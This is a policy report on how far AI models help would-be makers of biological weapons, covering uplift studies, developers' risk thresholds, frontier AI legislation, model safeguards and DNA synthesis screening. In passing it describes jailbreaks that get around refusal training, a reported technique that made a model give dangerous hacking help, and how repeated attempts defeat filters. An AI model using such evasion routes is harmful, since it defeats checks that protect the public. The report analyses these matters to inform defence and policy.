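If models increased novices' success in attacks as much as in this laboratory, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that a perfect control on models could prevent up to about 30% of successful attacks by novices. At the upper end of the range it could prevent up to 62%, and at the lower end none. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expect a weaker link between laboratory uplift and real-world risk. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Even if models caused all of that increase, a perfect control would only halve the risk, whereas the calculation above would suggest an 80% cut.

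### Larger gains at the computer

Models have helped novices much more with tasks that end in a written answer or a computer file. Early studies found little benefit even on these tasks. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 people showed at most a mild gain that was not statistically significant, according to Chan and colleagues. RAND likewise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams wrote with a model and those written without one.

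*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used mid-2025 models and found a very different result. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming skills worked on the longer computing problems, usually one each.

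In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices without models answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those with models answered just over 17% correctly, roughly three and a half times the share. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

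The benefit disappeared on one long virology task, where participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, which left less for a model to find. The result is hard to interpret because some models also refused to help with the task, and part of the instructions was missing by mistake. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a good part of the uplift on written tasks comes from finding and sorting published information, which a capable attacker could do without a model, only more slowly.

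The figures of 1.4 and 4.16 come from studies that measure different abilities, so Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such results directly. The computer tasks correspond to planning and design, and the trial by Hong and colleagues corresponds to the laboratory work that follows.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers cannot run an eight-week trial for every new model, so they mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own areas of expertise. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

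| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 59% |

The Claude models' scores come from a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) that Anthropic released in September 2026. Small differences among these scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order.

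The novices in the table did worse with models than o3 did on its own. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on most of their problem sets and concluded that people were not using the models as well as they could. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it, even on written tasks.

The test also covers much less than an attack would require. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released in November, states that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report's scores cover only the questions that need no images, so they are not comparable with those above.

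SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to create the virology test, combines several such benchmarks into one index in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. It finds that scores rise clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions, so a lower score can reflect better safeguards rather than weaker abilities. SecureBio expects dangerous ability to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold, because biological harm also depends on physical work.

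### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers nevertheless have to set thresholds, because their safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. A model meets the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

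In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, though it said it could not be fully confident either way. It judged that the model had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

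An exercise on crop disease gave the strongest evidence that the model was near the higher threshold. Anthropic paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop pathogen. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than every pair with one. Graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

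Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five biologists for Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the non-specialists. Specialists and non-specialists were close in both exercises, but every pair used the model, so the results don't show how far apart they would have been without it.

In a separate exercise on attack scenarios, five teams, each including a biologist with a doctorate, reported moderate to high help from Mythos 5 on most steps. They found it least useful for acquiring and producing the agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for biology, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None of Anthropic's experts has rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concluded that Mythos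 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either, because it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took expertise to catch.

OpenAI reached a similar position on its own scale. Its 2026 system card, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, covers a version of GPT-5.5 trained further for the life sciences. It rates the model's biological and chemical risk as High, which is below the top level, Critical.

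These findings are useful but much weaker evidence than a controlled trial. The companies assess their own products, the exercises involve a handful of people, and Anthropic did not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. CB-1 also depends on whether a model can "significantly help", which has no numerical definition. Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as reached is a reasonable precaution when the evidence is unclear, but it does not establish how much a model would help an attacker.

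Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest study is a comparison in Anthropic's June card, in which seven chemists had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the study was small, concerned chemical rather than biological weapons, and involved no laboratory work.

### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

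Researchers usually attribute the gap between written tests and laboratory results to tacit knowledge, but they disagree about how much protection the need for it still provides.

Those who doubt that models help novice attackers much can point to how novices fail. A beginner often cannot tell that an experiment has gone wrong or that a model's advice is mistaken, so does not know what to ask next. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but frequently made errors in the DNA task, which participants were poorly equipped to notice. Participants with and without access to the models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Between the second and eighth weeks, those who used the models became less confident in them, while those without them became more confident that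 a model would have helped. A real attacker would face the same difficulties without a stocked laboratory, and would have to succeed at every step.

The opposite argument starts with the group that had only the internet. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the complete beginners without models managed it. Five of them (6.6%) finished all the core tasks. That success rate is low for a student, but it is less reassuring when the threat is a determined attacker who can keep trying, or many people who each try once.

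Models also seem to provide knowledge that was supposed to come only from experience. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests on unpublished questions that were meant to be obscure to anyone who had not done the work. All the models scored above 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but below the 80% that experts achieved by consensus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI systems can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing o3's performance on the virology test.

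Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that goes further. According to this analysis, researchers have overstated the barrier, and current models can accurately guide someone through making a known human virus from synthetic DNA. The accuracy is an important finding because wrong advice helped hold back the novices of 2025, but somebody still has to carry out the work the model describes.

Much of the dispute is about whether novices fail because they lack the right advice at the right moment or because they lack practical skill. A better model that can analyse photographs or video of the experiment might supply the advice, but the skill takes months at the bench to develop, however good the model is. The 2025 trial suggests that both matter, since models helped people get further into the procedures but did not help more of them finish. A lack of tacit knowledge probably still stops most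 beginners. Better models, better training in how to use them and more time could all lower that barrier, so a government that relied on it would need to repeat the trial regularly.

Automation could also do some of the manual lab work. Chan and colleagues report that a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. An attacker without practical skill might then need access to a robot instead, and the robot's owner might notice what it was making.

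### Novices, trained biologists and well-resourced groups

Nearly all the controlled evidence concerns novices, who may not be the people models help most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues' trial found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of having models, but everyone in it was close to a beginner, so it could hardly have detected such a difference. In Anthropic's tests, which fit the suggestion better, users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

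The tacit-knowledge barrier is also lower for trained people. Junior researchers have used CRISPR-GPT, a set of AI agents built for gene editing, to plan and complete successful experiments. This shows that people with some training can turn a model's help into laboratory results, but not how well they would have done without it. Specialists in their own field mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They can also use a model to work in a neighbouring field, where they would otherwise need a colleague or consultant.

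Chan and colleagues expect models to improve the chances of well-resourced groups and states by a smaller proportion than those of novices, because these groups and states already have experts. The improvement could still matter more, because their chances start much higher. In an invented example, a model doubles a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and raises a skilled team's from 20% to 25%. If a thousand novices try for every such team, the model adds 0.1 expected successes among the novices and 0.05 from the team. If only a hundred novices try, it adds 0.01 among the novices, a fifth of what it adds from the team.

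Which of them should take priority therefore depends on how many people of each kind would make an attempt, which nobody knows. It also depends on how much models help a skilled team in the laboratory, and the public evidence on that is mostly expert ratings and exercises on paper. The trial with novices is only indirect evidence about either threshold, because CB-1 addresses people with a basic scientific education and CB-2 addresses skilled teams.

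## Rules on frontier models: what they reach and what they miss

Nobody knows how much the best AI models would help a novice or a skilled team make a biological weapon, so the case for regulating the models rests partly on forecasts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and detailed version of that case. The white paper lists 24 authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and research institutes. Some of those companies would have to follow the rules it proposes, and being listed as an author did not mean agreeing with every claim.

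### Why control a model before its release

Anderljung and colleagues first raise the possibility that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's average performance improves smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular abilities have sometimes jumped from one model size to the next, although researchers dispute how real these jumps are. No developer can test a general model on every task people might give it. After a model's release, users also discover better ways to instruct it, or connect it to other software, which can make it more capable without retraining.

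Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways around that training. Whether an answer does harm also often depends on who wants it and why, and the developer cannot know this when it builds the model.

Models also spread beyond their developers. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, users posted the weights on public websites within about a week. Researchers published an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, two years after DeepMind announced it.

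Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments should regulate the few developers, mostly before release, instead of looking for criminals among millions of users. They propose safety standards, reporting to regulators, outside testing and possibly a licence to release a model, similar to the one drug companies need to sell a drug. They also consider licences for development, because a thief can steal a model before its release, and cite the Select Agent Program as a precedent. But they think licensing is justified only if the evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate, and they say it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

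The premise about spread is the strongest of these. The premise about surprise is weaker for biology than for AI in general, since scores on virology tests have risen steadily with each generation of models and leading developers now check for dangerous biological abilities before release. The argument also has an internal problem, because if safeguards on released models are unreliable, a rule requiring developers to add them will be unreliable too. A developer can avoid this only by withholding the model from some or all users, which harms legitimate users the most.

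Anderljung and colleagues thought model rules would need support from other measures, and they wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for worrying sequences. They left narrow models, such as one that predicts how virulent a pathogen would be, out of their proposed rules because they thought more targeted rules would suit these better. They conceded that if millions of people could afford to build a frontier model, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

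### Is AI the wrong layer to regulate?

In early 2024, Dean Ball challenged several points of this reasoning by arguing that AI is the wrong layer of the production chain to regulate. He regards software as a form of knowledge, and he argued that governments cannot confine knowledge for long. His example was an open model released in late 2023 by the French start-up Mistral, which matched OpenAI's 2022 model GPT-3.5 with about a quarter of the parameters. Ball was right that other developers soon match a given level of ability. But a closed model stays on its developer's computers unless somebody steals or publishes it, and building an equivalent takes time.

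Ball's second point was that compute thresholds go out of date. He asked whether the legal threshold should fall by 10% if a better design cuts the computation needed to train a model by 10%, and what should happen if the saving applies only to some models. This is a serious problem for such thresholds, which are already a poor measure of biological danger, but a legislature can avoid it by choosing another way to decide which developers a rule covers.

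Ball also observed that someone planning a biological attack will not care whether he complies with a federal standard. But the standard applies to the developer, much as a prescription rule applies to the pharmacist, and the developer can refuse the attacker's request or close his account whatever the attacker thinks of the law. Ball's objection holds where no law-abiding company controls access to the model, as when the attacker runs a downloaded copy on his own computer.

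Ball argued that closing that route would require the government to remove open models, and the datasets and software used to build them, from the internet. He thought this would be impossible without something like China's Great Firewall, and unacceptable in a free country. This is a good argument against trying to control every model. A rule that covers only a handful of companies needs no firewall, but its supporters have to show that partial coverage does enough good to justify the burden.

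Ball preferred export controls on DNA synthesis equipment, mandatory screening of synthesis orders, and identity checks at data centres and at cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Anderljung and colleagues had also asked for synthesis screening, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to add rules on models to the physical controls.

Ball doubted that language models would add much to what was already on the internet. The later studies of novices contradict this for much of planning and design, but not clearly for laboratory work. Ball also thought that anyone with the expertise and equipment to make a novel weapon probably wouldn't need AI, but Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggests that trained biologists can use a model to work outside their own field. That exercise had no comparison group working without a model.

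His doubts about thresholds look stronger now than they did in 2024. He developed them in a 2025 paper, in which he also accepted a need for rules on frontier developers.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their proposal before Ball joined the White House science office. They use California's SB 1047 to show how a rule based on a model's features can fail. The bill, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more computing time to work through a problem before replying. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

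A law could apply to models based on their dangerous abilities instead of the computation used to train them. But researchers disagree about how to measure those abilities, and a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They expect this list of companies to change much more slowly than the list of top models, and estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups. A company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related firms as one, and the attempt would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

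They compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess it as a product. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole institution. A frontier model is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer monitors it, protects it from theft and connects it to other systems.

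In one of their examples, a developer keeps dangerous biological data out of its most capable AI agent but also owns a weaker model trained on such data. Each could pass a test on its own even though the two might be dangerous together. A regulator that supervises the company can ask how it keeps the two systems apart.

The proposal's weakness is its coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that it would be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer to that. Strict rules on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also invest heavily in protecting society from misuse. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, and many specialised biological models come from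 academic groups that spend a tiny fraction of $1 billion.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Specialised biological models such as ESM3 are mostly outside these rules.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not require government approval before a model is released. New York has the RAISE Act. Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before a major federal proposal in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

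The Trump administration had already tried to limit state regulation through an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Governors and members of Congress from both parties objected.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. Its frontier rules would have covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

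Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the one below. The higher tiers count a company together with its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
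|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
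| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed verification organisation to assess its risk controls continuously |

The bill therefore combines a compute threshold with the company-based approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan. The compute threshold still decides who is covered, so a company that spent billions on highly capable models just below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties. According to the bill's summary, a new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would protect small companies as computing becomes cheaper, but it wouldn't help if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

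The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons and covers incidents with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model's help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". This condition could matter a great deal, since part of the uplift on written tasks may come from finding and organising published information. A model that turned scattered papers into a clear plan would help an attacker even if every fact in the plan was public. Regulators or courts would have to decide whether the plan itself counted as publicly available.

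The verification organisations would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. The test is sensible in principle, but the evidence on biological uplift is too uncertain to give a precise answer. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

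The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the start of December 2026. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan began to rewrite the bill after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would stop states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

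### What the safeguards do

These laws and bills mostly require developers to explain their safeguards and follow their own plans. Developers still choose most of the safeguards, and they use four main kinds against biological misuse.

Developers can build refusals into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining dangerous requests. The model learns to turn down some questions about pathogens while answering others. This costs little to run, but the model has to judge a request from its wording and context, and a user who is refused can try again.

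Filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. A filter can catch an answer that the model should have refused, and a developer can update it without retraining the model. If refusals stopped 90% of dangerous requests and a filter stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through. More would get through if the same disguise fooled both the model and the filter.

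A low failure rate can also mislead when people can make many attempts. If a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after ten tries, the chance falls to about 10%. Monitoring accounts therefore makes a filter much more effective, provided the user can't open another account. One successful request is seldom enough, because an attacker would probably need many answers over weeks or months.

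Vetted access means the developer checks who a customer is, and sometimes what the work is for, before turning off some restrictions. This addresses the main weakness of filters, which can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question. But an insider with a real laboratory and a real affiliation would probably pass. All the other safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because a thief with a copy can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. As the LLaMA leak shows, vetting people to receive a copy is riskier than vetting them to use a model on the developer's computers, because the developer can close an account but can't retrieve a file.

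These measures burden legitimate biologists. A virologist who studies how viruses escape immunity needs much of the information that an attacker would want, so a cautious filter will sometimes block her work. Vetting can restore her access, but it takes time and favours people at well-known institutions. A student, a small company or a scientist in a country that the developer distrusts may find it harder to qualify. Weight security has almost no effect on her if she only needs answers, but it restricts her more if she wants to adapt the model herself or run it on confidential data that can't leave her laboratory.

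Developers can reduce these drawbacks by restricting only the small part of biology that bears on catastrophic harm. They then have to decide what belongs in that part, the same problem reviewers face with gain-of-function research.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models out of use through export controls, which were not designed for AI safety. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Export controls can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

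The trigger was a cybersecurity problem, not a biological one. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 give dangerous help with finding software weaknesses, according to the business website American Companies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The order applied only to foreigners. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Biologists who used Fable 5 for ordinary research lost access too. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

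The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. The order had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July but had no confirmed return date for Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. American Companies reports that subscribers could at first use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

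Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. That is a good result against a known technique, but it does not show how the filter would perform against a new one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks more broadly, saying that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That goal is hard to turn into a standard that other developers could follow.

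The suspension is relevant to biological risk because it shows how much control a government has over a closed model. One order to one company stopped public use of Fable 5 worldwide, which no rule could do to a model that people have already downloaded. The order also took effect before anyone had to show that the weakness had caused serious harm.

Nationality is a poor guide to who might misuse biology. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly, Americans would have kept their access, including any who were planning an attack. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, was an American scientist at a US Army laboratory. People who lost Fable 5 could also switch to an older Claude model or to another company's model. So the suspension could have prevented, at most, the harm that Fable 5 made possible beyond what those models did, and only for 18 days.

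Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would create such a process. As Rep. Trahan's office summarises it, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could come sooner but would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

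The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to connect a weakness like Fable 5's to a possible incident with at least 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would protect developers and their customers from poorly explained orders. It might also delay action on a biological weakness whose importance was still uncertain, which is what Fathom worries about.

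### The open-weight gap

Refusals, filters, vetting and emergency orders work only if the developer still controls the model. Once the developer has published the weights, an emergency order can stop further official downloads but has no effect on existing copies. Leaving dangerous data out of training is the main safeguard that remains in a published model, though others can partly reverse it, as they did with Evo 2.

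Open models also have large benefits. Anderljung and colleagues call them an important public good because they make AI cheaper and let academics study large models independently. They propose an exception for models with dangerous abilities, comparing it to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. A similar rule for biology would set a stricter standard for publishing weights than for offering a model as a service, because a developer can fix mistakes in the service later.

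Such a rule would bind only developers the government can regulate. If a foreign company published an equally capable model, attackers could use that instead. Rules on closed models therefore mainly delay attackers, and their value depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that other developers usually matched or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years. Mistral took about a year to release an open equivalent of GPT-3.5. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model with a similar approach only about four months later. These cases don't establish an average delay, and they don't show how quickly open models catch up in biology, since an open model could match a closed one in mathematics and still trail it in virology.

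### What a delay of months is worth

Righetti's central estimate of the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, before any further help from AI, is 0.15%. If closed models multiplied this by 1.4, the estimate for typical laboratory tasks in the trial with novices, they would add roughly 0.06 percentage points a year. If perfect safeguards kept that help from attackers until open models caught up four months later, they would prevent a third of a year's added risk. That is 0.02 percentage points, or about a one in 5,000 chance of preventing an epidemic. If the epidemic would have killed ten million people, the delay would save 2,000 lives on average.

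The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Across Righetti's range for the starting risk, the chance of preventing an epidemic runs from about one in 37,500 to one in 540. The multiplier is just as uncertain, and the true effect could be zero. Real safeguards are also imperfect, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that models could make attacks deadlier as well as more likely.

The result also holds if the added risk rises gradually and then levels off. A four-month delay moves the whole rise four months later, so the total risk avoided is still four months of the final added risk. If models keep becoming more dangerous, the risk avoided keeps growing, because attackers always have to work with what was available four months earlier.

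Delay is worth more if governments and companies use it to prepare. Developers could test a new model privately, tell officials which biological steps it makes easier, and give vaccine researchers access before open equivalents appear. Officials could update the lists that synthesis companies use for screening, or pay for better disease surveillance. These measures would still protect people after open models caught up.

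Only some of this work can be done in four months. A company can update a filter within days, and researchers can start a vaccine project within weeks if they have money and staff, but new factories, laboratories and laws take much longer. The FRONTIER Act, for example, had been before Congress for more than four months by December 2026.

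## DNA synthesis screening: controlling the step from sequence to physical material

A DNA sequence on a computer does nothing until someone turns it into physical material. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to do that, even if the customer designed the sequence with an AI model whose weights are public and which its developer can no longer recall. The company checks the order and the customer, so screening works the same way whether the design came from a closed model, an open model or a published paper. This is the main attraction of synthesis screening and one reason Dean Ball preferred physical controls to rules on models.

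ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. Synthetic DNA is harder to control than uranium because biologists routinely order it for harmless work, so suppliers have to find a few dangerous orders among many innocent ones.

### How a supplier checks an order

DNA suppliers screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Regulators call a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to one of these a sequence of concern. The supplier also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. If either check raises doubts, an employee looks more closely, and the supplier then ships, delays or refuses the order.

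A vaccine researcher and an attacker might order the same sequence, so software alone cannot tell them apart. ChinaTalk describes checking the customer as the harder part of screening. Like most identity checks, customer checks are weak against insiders.

When a sequence check leads a supplier to refuse an order, the refusal stops only that order. If the supplier also reports the order, investigators can look into the customer. Stored records can help investigators trace material after an attack.

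### From voluntary checks to a funding condition

Suppliers began screening before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* ordered a piece of smallpox DNA to a residential address. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the resulting controversy may have pushed governments and industry to act. In 2007, a federal advisory board recommended developing screening infrastructure for suppliers and their customers.

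Some specialists opposed regulation at that stage. Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to change as technology develops, so the government should encourage voluntary guidelines instead. The United States largely followed this advice. The main suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members commit to screening orders and customers, and the federal health department published voluntary guidance in 2010.

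The two approaches differed in how much they left to human judgement. The federal method used software that considered only an order's closest match in a database of known sequences. Consortium members had a person assess every match, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Health officials acknowledged criticism of their method but replied that it would be difficult to write clear criteria for when a person should step in. Regulators of pathogen research struggle with the same choice between simple rules and expert review.

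The health department revised its guidance in October 2023. The new version covered RNA as well as DNA, since laboratories can convert one into the other. It also covered benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Federal Register (2023) gives the growing number of these machines as one reason for the revision. According to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the guidance asks the machines' manufacturers to check customers and to identify sequences of concern before the machines make them.

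The White House science office (OSTP) made screening a funding condition in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published on 29 April 2024. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. No law forced suppliers to comply, but those that refused would lose the business of most American universities.

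A year later, President Trump's Executive Order 14292, which also led to the July 2026 research policy, required the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the replacement had to include ways to enforce it. The deadline passed in August 2025. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the science office that, more than 400 days after the order, it was still unclear whether a new framework existed.

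The old framework's status in the meantime was unclear. ChinaTalk describes the administration as having scrapped it, while ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* stated only that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected a stricter stage to begin on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Ram noted that guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

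### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It is called the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. It takes effect in stages and will apply in full from October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The table compares the policy with the 2024 framework and is based partly on a guide to the framework by the Johns Hopkins Center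 for Health Security. A nucleotide is one letter of the genetic code.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sequence | Suppliers check each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, with changes due in October 2026 | Suppliers check every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Screening software | Suppliers choose their own and apply NIST standards where these exist | NIST verifies the software and maintains the list of sequences of concern |
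| Proof of compliance | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests suppliers and their software with simulated attacks |
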